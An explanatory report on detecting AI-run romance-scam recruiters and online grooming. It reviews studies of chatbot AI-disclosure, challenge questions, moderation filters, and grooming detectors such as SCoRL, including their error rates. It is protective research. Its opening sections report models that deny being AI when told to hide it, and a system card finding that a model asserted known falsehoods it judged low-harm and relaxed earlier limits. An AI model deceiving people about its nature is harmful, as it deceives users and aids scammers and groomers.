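| Instruction to the model | Six text models in Gausen and colleagues | Six best models in *RealityTest* |
|---|---|---|
| No role, or a helpful assistant | Near 100% for most | 75–91% |
| A role or persona | Under 50% for most | 52–78% |
| Hide being an AI | Below 1.5% | 3–27% |

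Disclosure rates also vary with the situation, even when the system prompt doesn't mention disclosure. Across the 17 text models, *RealityTest* reports disclosure rates of 17% in dating scenarios and 23% in financial scams, compared with 72% when the model was collecting information for a service. Models therefore disclosed least often in the settings that most resemble a scam funnel.

These percentages can't be compared directly across studies because the studies define disclosure differently. *RealityTest* requires the model to identify itself unambiguously as an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) also accepts a denial of human experience, even if the model stays in character.

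Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 offers some indirect evidence about models released since these tests. Mythos 5.1 complied more often than other recent Claude models with system-prompt requests to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the falsehood to be low-harm. A claim to be human in a friendly chat could easily look low-harm. Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a long conversation.

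Even a perfectly honest model would help only the people who ask whether it is an AI. The institute's researchers gave 784 people in 49 countries short scenarios and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the replies contained a direct question, and 37% did not probe the partner's identity at all. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because they might offend a real match. The participants had been told to find out, so someone enjoying a new friendship would presumably ask even less often.

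The provider can read instructions telling a model to hide that it is an AI. Such instructions alone are weak evidence of fraud, because role-play games and companion apps may have good reasons to keep a model in character.

### Challenge questions

A person can test a chat partner by setting a task that an AI is likely to get wrong. *Are You Human?* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky, 2024) tested two kinds of challenge on nine leading models of the time. Explicit challenges were tasks that are easy for most people, such as counting a letter in a word or saying whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. They exposed the AI in 78.4% of cases. Implicit challenges were messages meant to make the model drop its assigned role, and they worked in 22.9% of cases.

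People passed the explicit challenges 78% of the time, compared with 56% for the best model. Anyone who treats a wrong answer as proof of an AI would catch the average model in that test 78% of the time, but would also wrongly accuse a real person 22% of the time. If one chat partner in 100 is an AI, only about one accusation in 29 would be correct. The test is even weaker against the best model, which is only twice as likely as a person to answer wrongly. Asking several questions would be more reliable, but it would be strange to do this with a new friend.

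The 2024 success rates probably no longer hold. The explicit challenges relied on particular weaknesses in that year's models, and the researchers published the question set, so developers could train on it. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as an advance in mathematical reasoning, and such a model is unlikely to fail at comparing two decimals. In their later paper, Gressel and colleagues still recommend challenge questions, and suggest specific counting and spatial tasks at which humans consistently do better. A new set might work for a while, but it would need retesting on each new generation of models, and on a group of people to measure how often humans fail.

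Some accounts also mix human and AI replies. In the 2024 study by Gressel and colleagues, many participants who were supposed to show how humans respond to implicit challenges turned out to be using language models. In the scam compounds, a worker who pastes in ChatGPT's replies can answer a challenge personally. The worker would pass and might then go back to using the model for the next message.

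Few people try such methods. In *RealityTest*, 3.2% of the replies tried to exploit a known weakness of AI systems, and 10.7% asked the partner to do something, such as join a video call. A call can rule out a simple text agent, but it won't expose every fraud. The compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues about face-swapping software for short "verification" calls, and the Chinese dating-app studio hired real people to appear on camera.

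### Filters that judge one message at a time

Software might detect what people rarely notice. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters available to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They ran every message through each filter and counted a conversation as flagged if any message triggered that filter.

The researchers thought it unethical to send real romance-baiting conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each type. The romance-baiting dialogues covered seven days of first contact and trust-building and stopped before the financial stage. Three specialists checked a random 40% of them for realism.

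| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Llama Guard did well on the tax scams, which used urgent and threatening language. OpenAI's tool and Perspective mainly detect abusive language, and they missed all the tax and e-commerce scams. OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the romance-baiting dialogues, but the researchers read them and judged every flag to be mistaken. For example, the tool had labelled an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The few romance-baiting flags from the other two tools were also mistaken, so Gressel and colleagues report a detection rate of 0% for romance baiting.

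The paper's "FPR" column is mislabelled. It gives the share of flags that were wrong, and it shows 100% for romance-baiting. All 250 romance-baiting dialogues were scams, so a false positive rate can't be calculated from them. The e-commerce results confirm what the column means, because Llama Guard flagged 189 dialogues and five wrong flags would give the printed figure of 2.65%.

The usable false positive rates come from the ordinary chats. Llama Guard and OpenAI's tool each flagged one of 250 (0.4%), and Perspective flagged none. A single flag is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the true rate could be about 2%.

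OpenAI's tool flagged 47 romance-baiting dialogues and only one ordinary chat, but a difference in length could produce this pattern even if the tool can't detect romance baiting at all. Each romance-baiting dialogue ran to between 210 and 350 turns, and a single flagged message was enough for the dialogue to count as flagged. A tool that wrongly flags one message in about 1,300 would flag 18.8% of dialogues with 280 turns, whatever they were about. If the ordinary chats were much shorter, a long and innocent friendship would have a far higher chance than 0.4% of setting off the filter.

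The synthetic dialogues were probably easier to recognise than real ones, since GPT-4.1 had instructions to include typical manipulation tactics, but the filters still missed them. This is good evidence that a developer can't rely on these particular tools. The test didn't cover companies' own investigations, such as the one that led OpenAI to Date Bait.

### Detectors that read the whole conversation

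Gressel and colleagues conclude that defences should follow the course of a conversation, an approach child-safety researchers have also studied. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a small test in which GPT-4o assigned messages from the Line app to the stages of Whitty's model, and also argues for using context.

Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a detector of this type to warn the person receiving the messages. To avoid rereading the whole chat each time, the system uses a language model to summarise the conversation after the first three messages and update the summary every five messages, or every two if the threat looks high. Another component decides whether the conversation is leading to a scam, using the summary, recent messages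 and the results of checks on links, phone numbers and email addresses.

The detector identified all 83 scams in a public collection of romance fraud. On a new benchmark of 278 conversations covering eight types of scam, it was right 97.8% of the time, with six errors. Neither result gives a false positive rate, because the first collection contained only scams and the overall accuracy on the second doesn't distinguish missed scams from false alarms.

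The contrast with the filters' 0% may partly reflect the different material used in the two tests. Adnan and colleagues designed their system to detect signs such as contradictions in the sender's identity, secrecy, urgency, requests for money and a move to another channel. A full scam can contain all of these. The dialogues that the filters missed ended before anyone asked for money, and an agent that only screens people might show none of these signs except the move to another app.

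Detection speed also depends on evidence. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) tests a detector called EARS on customer-service conversations in which customers gradually reveal what has happened to them. EARS typically identified the right kind of scam within one or two turns of the first evidence, and waiting one extra turn raised its accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points. Language models with a direct prompt and no special training were not reliable enough. These turns are counted from the first evidence of a scam, which might never appear in most of the invented agent's 400 conversations.

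*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to early detection. The benchmark contains 11,573 structured conversations built from 177,989 scam reports from the public. Models had to estimate whether a conversation was nearing its end and predict what the scammer would do next. They picked up some cues but struggled to track how the risk rose from turn to turn.

Even this collection probably leaves out most of what a first-stage recruiter does, because it contains only conversations that someone recognised as a scam and reported. Someone an agent dropped after a few days of small talk would have had little reason to report anything. A fair test of first-stage detection would need those abandoned conversations, mixed with ordinary chats between strangers.

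## How grooming detectors work and how well they score

Child-safety researchers have built and tested detectors for a similar problem, online grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to exploit the child sexually. Like a romance scam, grooming starts with friendly talk and moves in steps towards a harmful request, so a useful detector has to raise an alert before the conversation ends. Published detectors find nearly all the grooming chats in the standard test data. However, the one with the best-timed alerts learns to ignore small talk and personal questions, which make up most of what an AI first-stage recruiter would write.

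### The stages of luring

Luring communication theory, which Loreen Olson and colleagues set out in 2007, describes how an adult draws a child in through conversation. As Vogt, Leser and Akbik explain in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (2021), the adult and child exchange personal information and begin to build trust in the first stage. In the second, the "cycle of entrapment", the adult deepens that trust, makes sexual topics seem normal, isolates the child and arranges a meeting. The first stage is hard to detect, and even the second can resemble a consensual conversation.

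Researchers who label chats according to this theory usually sort messages into three categories: exchange of personal information, grooming and approach. "Grooming" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere and covers only messages that escalate the conversation, for instance by introducing sexual topics. "Approach" covers attempts to arrange physical contact. Anything else goes into a fourth group, "others".

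Rachel O'Connell's older, six-stage model shows more clearly where screening takes place. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) describes the first stage as friendship forming, when the adult asks for a name, age and location, and often for a picture to confirm that the other person is a child. In the second, relationship forming, they talk about family and school. In the third, risk assessment, the adult asks whether parents are watching. These questions help the adult decide whether to continue, much as questions about money and family help scam workers decide. O'Connell also held that the stages need not come in order.

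### Adults in place of children

Real grooming chats are very hard to obtain, and many countries make it illegal to possess sexual chats involving children except as part of a criminal investigation. Nearly all research therefore relies on chats published by the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose trained volunteers posed as children in public chat rooms until 2019. The published chats are with adults who were later convicted. Three overlapping datasets draw on this material.

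| Dataset | Grooming chats | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| PAN12 | Short segments, 2.58% of about 222,000 | Short segments from public chat rooms and Omegle |
| ChatCoder2 | 497 complete chats, 155 of them with labelled messages | None |
| PANC | The 497 complete chats, also cut into 3,179 segments | 29,331 segments from PAN12 |

PAN12 comes from a 2012 competition to identify sexual predators. The task is harder because the ordinary chats include sexual conversations between consenting adults on Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. The organisers started a new segment whenever a conversation paused for more than 25 minutes, so it is impossible to tell how early in the full chat a detector reacted. Predators are rarer among users than among segments. *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators* (2017) counts 254 among more than 218,000 users in the test portion, or about one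 in 860.

Vogt and colleagues created PANC to measure how early detectors flag grooming. ChatCoder2 had complete grooming chats but no ordinary chats to compare them with, so the team added ordinary segments from PAN12. A complete grooming chat averages 2,075 messages, and an ordinary segment 36. A detector that ignored the text and had a 1-in-1,000 chance of raising an alert after each message would flag about 87% of chats with 2,075 messages, but under 4% of those with 36. Flagging every complete grooming chat is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognize grooming.

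Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators*, point out that the volunteer decoys often tried to get offenders to be sexually explicit and arrange a meeting, which a real child would not usually do. The grooming chats also lack the forceful persuasion and extortion found in real cases, use old slang and contain no emojis. The ordinary chats include hardly any conversations between people who are close to each other, such as couples or old friends.

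*Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) notes that the standard Perverted Justice data contain hardly any chats by offenders who spend little time on each target and switch to another when they don't quickly get what they want. The data thus consist largely of chats by patient offenders who stayed with one supposed child. This gap matters particularly for recruitment funnels, because a recruiter who screens many people and drops most of them behaves similarly to the missing offenders.

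### The two-tier detector

Vogt and colleagues built a detector with two parts. The first is a classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they trained to label segments as grooming or ordinary. In a running chat, it classifies a sliding window of the latest 50 messages. When message 60 arrives, for example, it classifies messages 11 to 60.

The second part looks only at the classifier's last ten verdicts and raises an alert if more than five are positive. Suppose the windows ending at messages 55, 57, 58, 60, 61 and 62 are positive. After message 61, only five of the last ten windows are positive, so there is no alert. Message 62 brings the count to six and triggers one.

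The detector stops at its first alert, but it never labels a running chat safe, because a chat that opens harmlessly can still turn into grooming. Raising the threshold above five makes alerts more precise, but they come later and the detector misses more grooming.

The researchers tested three versions of BERT. The middle-sized one, BERT-base, did best overall, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall (true positive rate) of 0.96. Its median alert on complete grooming chats came after 18 messages, so the detector evidently classifies windows before they contain 50 messages.

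Those scores combine two different tests. Vogt and colleagues had no complete ordinary chats, so they measured precision and recall on segments, about 11% of which came from grooming chats, and measured earliness on the complete grooming chats. The 0.82 is therefore not the precision of a system that monitors whole conversations. The researchers say their models are not ready for real use.

### Putting accuracy and speed into one number

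A detector can easily be early if it flags everyone, or accurate if it waits until the end. Latency-weighted F1 combines the two qualities. F1 itself combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. The next step gives each correct alert a penalty that depends on *l*, the number of messages exchanged before it:

penalty(*l*) = −1 + 2 / (1 + exp(−*p*(*l* − 1)))

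An alert after the first message has no penalty, and the penalty approaches 1 as the chat goes on. The constant *p* sets how quickly it rises. The last two formulas are:

speed = 1 − the median penalty of the correct alerts

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

For example, if researchers want the penalty to reach 0.5 at message 101, they must set *p* to ln 3 / 100, or about 0.011. If the median correct alert comes at message 51, exp(−*p* × 50) is 0.577, so the penalty is −1 + 2/1.577, or 0.268. The speed is then 1 − 0.268, or 0.732, and an F1 of 0.8 becomes a latency-weighted F1 of 0.8 × 0.732, or 0.586.

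The result depends heavily on *p*, which sets how quickly the penalty for a late alert grows. By convention, *p* is set so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median chat length, which is 1,055 messages for the complete grooming chats. Vogt and colleagues thought this far too late and set the 0.5 point at message 90, by which point the median labelled chat contains about 20 grooming messages. An alert at message 51 has a speed of 0.70 under their setting and 0.97 under the convention.

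The median also hides slow alerts. If 51 of 100 correct alerts come at message 18 and the other 49 come after a meeting, the speed is the same as if all 100 had come at message 18. The number of alerts that came before harm would be more useful for child protection, but neither PANC's labels nor this score can provide it.

### SCoRL: learning when to stop

If every part of a grooming chat carries the label "grooming", a model trained on whole chats learns that a greeting in such a chat is dangerous and an identical greeting elsewhere is harmless. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with speed control reinforcement learning (SCoRL), which uses a label for each turn, meaning each message in the conversation.

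The labels come from the 155 ChatCoder2 chats in which earlier researchers had marked the stages of luring. An and colleagues count grooming and approach turns as risky. They count exchanges of personal information as harmless because these also happen in ordinary conversations, and they count everything in "others" as harmless too.

A model related to BERT first learns to predict whether the current turn is risky, given up to 50 earlier turns. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the final layers, which decide after each turn whether to continue or to stop and raise an alert. The reward depends on the outcome of that decision.

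| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Alert on a risky turn | Plus the speed |
| Alert on a harmless turn | Minus the speed |
| No alert by the end of an ordinary chat | +1 |
| No alert by the end of a grooming chat | −1 |

The model receives no reward for continuing until the chat ends. With the settings from the worked example, an alert at turn 51 earns 0.732 if that turn is risky and loses 0.732 if it is harmless. A wrong alert on the first turn loses a full point, which strongly discourages premature alerts. When An and colleagues replaced the speed with a constant reward of 1 or −1, precision fell from 0.475 to 0.158.

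The researchers tested SCoRL on 69 complete grooming chats and 11,733 ordinary segments, treating each segment as a whole chat. They also retrained the two-tier detector and tested their own model as it was before reinforcement learning.

| Detector | Turn-level precision | Turn-level recall | Chat-level precision | Chat-level recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tier, BERT-base | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.215 | 1.000 |
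| Turn labels only | 0.202 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 1.000 |
| SCoRL | 0.475 | 0.983 | 0.548 | 0.986 |

### Why the two scorings disagree

Chat-level scoring counts any alert in a grooming chat as correct, while turn-level scoring also requires the alert to come on a risky turn. The published rates imply the following numbers of chats.

| Detector | Grooming chat, risky turn | Grooming chat, harmless turn | Grooming chat, no alert | Ordinary chat, alert |
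|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tier, BERT-base | 15 | 54 | 0 | 252 |
| Turn labels only | 22 | 47 | 0 | 40 |
| SCoRL | 59 | 9 | 1 | 56 |

The two-tier detector raised 321 alerts, 69 of them in grooming chats, so its chat-level precision is 0.215. Only 15 of those 69 came on a risky turn. Turn-level scoring counts the other 54 as false alarms, which lowers precision to 0.047. SCoRL's precision drops far less under turn-level scoring because only nine of its 68 alerts in grooming chats came on harmless turns.

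Turn-level recall is misleading, however. The two-tier detector got a perfect score even though it caught only 15 of 69 grooming chats at a risky moment. The figures fit only if the recall calculation excludes the 54 early alerts. If early alerts counted as misses, recall would be 22% for the two-tier detector and 86% for SCoRL. With only 69 chats, SCoRL's figure is also uncertain by several percentage points either way.

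The middle row shows the model trained on turn labels alone, without reinforcement learning. It raised fewer alerts in ordinary chats than SCoRL did (40 versus 56) without missing any grooming. It also had a better latency-weighted F1 at chat level (0.489 versus 0.401). Reinforcement learning mainly made the model wait for a risky turn before raising an alert, which increased the turn-level score from 0.211 to 0.365.

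Whether waiting is an improvement depends on what an alert is for. A moderator who must justify blocking an account needs a message to point to, and SCoRL usually supplies one. Someone who wants to warn a child would prefer an alert during the small talk, provided the alert is well founded. The two-tier detector flagged every grooming chat and only a small minority of the ordinary ones, so its alerts were not random. But it may have learned to recognise where the text came from, because its grooming examples are conversations with decoys, while its ordinary ones come from different chat rooms and may begin mid-conversation.

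Vogt and colleagues found evidence of such a shortcut. They show two excerpts from grooming chats that the largest version of their detector flagged but that, in their view, could just as well have come from a couple. Affectionate talk distinguishes the two classes in PANC because PANC's ordinary chats include so few couples, but it would not do so on a real messaging service.

The mix of chats also affects the scores. When An and colleagues kept only 690 of the ordinary chats, SCoRL's turn-level precision rose from 0.475 to 0.819, although the detector had not changed.

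### Larger language models

BERT and its relatives are tiny by current standards, but newer models have little room to beat them on PAN12. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to recognise conversations with a groomer in them. It reached an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for a support vector machine, an older method that here relied on word frequencies. The main difference was in precision, which was 0.99 for Llama and 0.90 for the support vector machine.

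Both models classified complete conversations, so the test didn't measure how early they could detect grooming. The test may also have been too easy. The data contained 5,753 predatory conversations but only 394 groomers, or about 15 conversations each. If the researchers assigned conversations to training and testing at random, the models had probably trained on other conversations by most of the groomers in the test.

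A second version of the model was tested on identifying groomers rather than grooming conversations, using the competition's original division of the data. It scored 0.99 on every measure, including accuracy. These scores are hard to interpret because only about one in 860 of the original test users was a predator. A 1% error rate would mean far more errors than predators, which is incompatible with a precision of 0.99. The scores may be averages over groomers and everyone else, or the researchers may have cut them off at two decimals instead of rounding them.

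In the same study, an automatic classifier rated the tone as positive in 47% of grooming conversations and 26% of ordinary ones. The study attributes the difference to the flattery and attention groomers use to keep a child talking. An AI recruiter would probably be friendly too, but so are many customer-service bots, and the classifier rated the tone as negative in more than half of the grooming conversations.

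*Helpful or Harmful?* (2024) tested six general chatbots without special training, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on excerpts from Perverted Justice chats and found none clearly suitable for grooming prevention. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Work on related problems suggests that language models are most useful for taking context into account. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), a language-model classifier that considered the surrounding conversation beat two baseline classifiers at finding harassment. Harassment is usually openly hostile, though, and a patient groomer avoids open hostility. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) lists delay, cost and inconsistent output among the remaining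 obstacles for large services. SCoRL's small model needs about 23 milliseconds per turn on one consumer graphics card, so a service could run it on every message much more cheaply than a large model.

Few studies of any kind look at the stages of grooming. In *Toward Integrated Solutions*, An, Silva and colleagues (2025) review publications up to December 2025 and count 32 computational studies that aim to detect grooming, but only four that aim to identify its stages. More powerful models cannot make up for missing data, and in *Luring as a Proxy*, Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach (2026) still name data scarcity as the reason research on automated detection remains limited.

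### Training without collecting private chats

Better data would have to come from real conversations, which users have good reason to keep private. Chehbouni and colleagues tested federated learning, which trains a model while keeping the messages on users' phones. A server sends the current model to many phones, and each phone trains it on its own chats and returns only the changes to the model. The server averages these changes and starts another round.

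This method is hard to apply to grooming because hardly any phone would contain an example of it, and a model trained only on ordinary chats cannot learn the difference. Chehbouni and colleagues therefore gave each simulated phone a small public sample with equal numbers of grooming and ordinary segments.

The changes a phone sends back can still reveal something about its messages. To limit this, the researchers used differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's or message's influence on the result. The parameter ε measures how much influence remains. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a very small allowance for failure.

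The team compared several versions on PANC, with a simpler BERT-based classifier than the one Vogt and colleagues had trained.

| Training method | F1 | Speed | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats on one server | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Federated, no noise | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Federated, noise in each phone's text data | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Federated, noise during training on the phone | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
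| Federated, noise added by the server | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

In this simulation, federated training, which keeps the chats on the phones, performed about as well as central training once the researchers adjusted both models to flag 1% of ordinary segments. Central training had a slightly higher F1 (0.85 against 0.83), and federated training had a slightly higher latency-weighted F1 (0.61 against 0.59). Federated training's apparent advantage before the adjustment came mostly from the two models' different alert thresholds.

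Adding noise on the server hides a user's entire contribution, but users have to trust the server because it receives their changes before adding the noise. Adding noise on the phone during training avoids this, but it protects single examples rather than a child's whole chat history. Adding noise to the text data protects messages at the earliest stage, but it harms detection the most.

Similar methods exist for detecting scams, but their results are harder to judge. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), which combines federated learning with scam detection, reports an F1 of 0.98 and a miss rate of 0.124 for one BERT model on the same data. A model that missed 12.4% of scams could not have an F1 above 0.93, so the two figures must use different scales or definitions.

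Detection on the phone would suit encrypted apps. Vogt and colleagues tested MobileBERT, a version of BERT small enough for phones, which reached a latency-weighted F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.81 for BERT-base. But in the invented case, each of the 400 phones would hold one friendly chat, and federated training would not bring those chats together for comparison.

### What sets off an early alert

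An and colleagues checked which kind of turn triggered each detector in the grooming chats. Nearly half of the two-tier detector's alerts came on turns in the "others" category, and another 29% came during the exchange of personal information. For SCoRL, 71% of alerts came on turns in the grooming category. On average, both detectors raised their alerts within the first fifth of the conversation, but that can still be several hundred messages in a chat of average length.

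Under SCoRL's labels, almost everything the invented agent writes would count as personal information or "others", so a detector that followed the labels perfectly would raise no alert in nearly all of the 400 conversations. An and colleagues chose these labels to reduce false alarms, but as a result their training penalizes alerts during screening, most heavily at the start.

SCoRL's reward scheme doesn't suit a handoff either. Suppose a recruiter moves a conversation to another app before any risky turn. If the trainers label the conversation as ordinary, the model earns a point for missing the recruiter. If they label it as dangerous, the model loses a point for never raising an alert, but it also loses something for raising one, because every turn counts as harmless. It then loses least by raising the alert as late as possible. SCoRL would need different labels to learn to recognise a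 first-stage recruiter.

Detectors can also label specific behaviours within grooming. For *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?* (2022), Cook, Zilka and colleagues had an expert mark eleven behaviours in 6,772 messages from offenders in 24 Perverted Justice chats. One behaviour, "testing boundaries", includes questions that gauge whether the other person is willing to engage, so it comes close to receptivity screening. It appeared in 31% of the messages, and the best model detected it with 70% precision and 76% recall.

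Context also improved detection of rapport building, another early behaviour. F1 rose from 61% when the model was given one message to 81% when it was given five. Cook and colleagues examined the single-message model's errors and found that it recognised compliments but missed everyday friendliness, such as a question about someone's spring break. The boundary-testing model, by contrast, wrongly flagged practical questions about when to meet.

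Those results come only from messages by known offenders. The models had to tell one offender behaviour from another, but never an offender's question from the same question asked by a harmless stranger. Platforms face that second task, which is probably much harder. Labelling also takes a lot of time, with more than 600 hours spent on the 24 chats.

Other researchers treat early questions as a warning sign on their own. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of a gaming platform popular with children, instructed a language model to put trust building, requests for a person's age and attempts to move to another platform in the most unsafe category. A classifier with this rule could flag a recruiter's first few messages, but it would also flag two children who want to continue their game on another service. On a dating site, where people routinely ask each other's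 age and move to a messaging app, it would flag a large share of successful matches.

Professional outreach may offer a more useful model for labelling the first stage. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) uses artificial LinkedIn-style conversations, some about recruitment, in which a stranger makes contact and may be trying to extract personal details. In 400 of them, human annotators marked the first message that asks for identifying information and judged whether the whole conversation was malicious. These labels record the early request without treating every such request as an attack. The annotators rated 57 of the 400 conversations as highly ambiguous.

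## False positives in grooming detection

A grooming detector that flags an innocent conversation puts an innocent person under suspicion of a serious crime. In the PANC test, the two-tier BERT-base detector wrongly flagged about 2.1% of ordinary chats, and SCoRL wrongly flagged 0.5%. If one conversation in 10,000 involved grooming, only about 1 in 200 alerts from BERT-base and 1 in 50 from SCoRL would be correct. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reports that its moderators confirm 87% of the cases its detector flags. That figure doesn't measure how many innocent conversations the detector examined or how much grooming it missed.

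### Error rates in the PANC test

An and colleagues compare false positive rates in a chart and don't state them in their text, but their precision and recall figures are enough to calculate them:

false alarms = correct alerts × (1 − precision) / precision

SCoRL detected 68 of the 69 grooming chats with a precision of 0.548. That precision implies 56 false alarms (68 × 0.452 / 0.548) among 11,733 ordinary chats, a false positive rate of 0.48%.

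| Detector | Correct alerts | False alarms | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tier, MobileBERT | 69 | 511 | 4.4% |
| Two-tier, BERT-base | 69 | 252 | 2.1% |
| SCoRL | 68 | 56 | 0.5% |
| Turn labels only | 69 | 40 | 0.3% |

MobileBERT, the version of BERT optimised for phones, has the highest false positive rate. Vogt and colleagues also ran BERT-base on a phone, but it took about three times as long. Speed matters on encrypted apps, where the detector has to run on the user's device.

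Allowing only for chance, SCoRL's 56 false alarms are consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 0.36% to 0.62%. The choice of test chats probably affects the measured rate more than chance does. An and colleagues show a consensual sexual chat in which the two-tier detector raised an alert and SCoRL did not. But PANC has so few chats between couples that the rates are weak evidence of how either detector would treat people who are close to each other.

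### When grooming is rare

Nobody knows what share of private conversations involve grooming, and it surely differs between a children's game and a work email service. If the share were, for illustration, one in 10,000, a million conversations would include 100 that involve grooming and 999,900 innocent ones. SCoRL would flag about 99 of the 100, along with about 4,770 innocent ones.

| Share of conversations that are grooming | Correct alerts, BERT-base | Correct alerts, SCoRL |
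|---|---|---|
| 1 in 171 (the PANC test) | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 216 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,149 | 1 in 485 |

At the illustrative base rate, a conversation that SCoRL flags is still about 200 times as likely to be grooming as one picked at random. It is therefore sensible to use alerts to decide what a moderator should read first, but an alert is very weak grounds for calling the police.

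The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly a fiftieth of SCoRL's, for half of all alerts to be correct at this base rate. PANC's 11,733 ordinary chats are too few to show that a detector had achieved this. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in any of them, its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.026%, and then only about 28% of its alerts would be correct.

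### Long conversations

SCoRL's 0.5% is the risk of a false alarm in a short chat, since the ordinary test chats average only 36 turns. Two friends may write to each other for years, and a detector that keeps monitoring them has another chance to make a mistake with every message.

The grooming chats in the test average 2,050 turns, or about 57 stretches of 36 turns. If each stretch of an innocent chat of that length carried the same independent 0.48% risk of an alert, the chance of no alert would be 0.9952 to the power of 57, or 76%, so SCoRL would flag about 24% of such chats. The same calculation gives 71% for BERT-base.

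Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because they probably cluster. A detector that mistakes one couple's affectionate teasing for grooming is likely to do so again the next week, but may never flag two colleagues who discuss football. Repeated mistakes about the same couple don't increase the number of flagged chats. In the extreme case, where the detector always flags the same pairs and no others, the share of chats flagged would stay at 0.5% however long people talked.

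Other differences could push the share above 24%. Long conversations are often between people who know each other well, and PANC barely covers such people. An ordinary test chat of average length also ends before SCoRL has its full context of 50 earlier turns. An and colleagues preferred longer ordinary chats for training, but those averaged only 121 turns.

A service with its own data could avoid the problem by counting false alarms per user per year. This would also show how many people the errors affect, which a rate per chat does not.

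### What live services measure

Companies that run grooming detectors have much more data than academic researchers, but they publish little about errors. In 2021, Vogt and colleagues knew of no details about the measured performance of any live system, including Microsoft's Project Artemis. Microsoft developed Artemis with Roblox, the chat services Kik and The Meet Group, and the child-safety organisation Thorn. It used the technique on Xbox Live and Skype and licensed it free to other services.

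More figures come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers scanning under a temporary EU law in 2023 and 2024. It lists Artemis among the available tools but gives no accuracy figure for it. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo submitted data. The error rates are the companies' own numbers and do not come from an independent audit. Each company also chose its own method of calculation.

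| Company | Error ratio, 2024 | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yubo | 13% | Cases in which moderators took no action | Cases automatically flagged as grooming |
| Google | 0.54% | Items that reviewers did not confirm as abuse material | Items automatically flagged as abuse material |
| Meta | 0.12% | Items restored and account actions reversed | Items the company acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | Account actions reversed | Appeals, of which there were none |
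| Microsoft | None given | – | – |

Only Yubo reported detecting grooming. Google's figure comes from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The best-known tool of this kind, PhotoDNA, has an estimated false positive rate of no more than 1 in 50 billion. A friendly message has no such fingerprint to match, so these low rates don't measure how accurate grooming detection is.

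Meta's reversal rate depends heavily on the denominator. In 2024, the company reversed about 1,800 decisions, which is 0.12% of the items it acted on but 2.3% of the roughly 76,900 that users appealed. Neither percentage includes mistakes that nobody contested.

Yubo's 13% is the share of flags that were wrong, down from 20% the year before. The European Commission also reports this result as an "accuracy" of 87%, which under the definitions used here is the detector's precision as judged by Yubo's own moderators. The figure may not cover grooming alone, because the Commission notes that Yubo's data also relate to newly made abuse images.

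If one conversation in 10,000 were grooming, even a detector that caught every case would need a false positive rate of about 0.0015%, roughly 1/300 of SCoRL's, to reach 87% precision. SCoRL would reach 87% only if about 1 conversation in 32 were grooming. Yubo's detector may flag only blatant cases, or examine only conversations that already look risky. Moderators may also have acted on some flagged cases for other reasons, such as harassment between adults. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many conversations the detector examined and how much grooming it missed.

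Measuring errors by human review also penalizes early detection. If a detector correctly flags a groomer after 18 friendly messages, a moderator may find nothing to act on and record a false alarm. The same detector would appear more precise if it flagged the groomer only after a sexual message.

The Commission also confuses precision with the false positive rate when describing other tools. It says Thorn's image classifier has "a 99% precision rate", "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the files the classifier examines are abuse material. If only one file in 10,000 were abuse material, a 0.1% false positive rate would mean a precision of about 9%.

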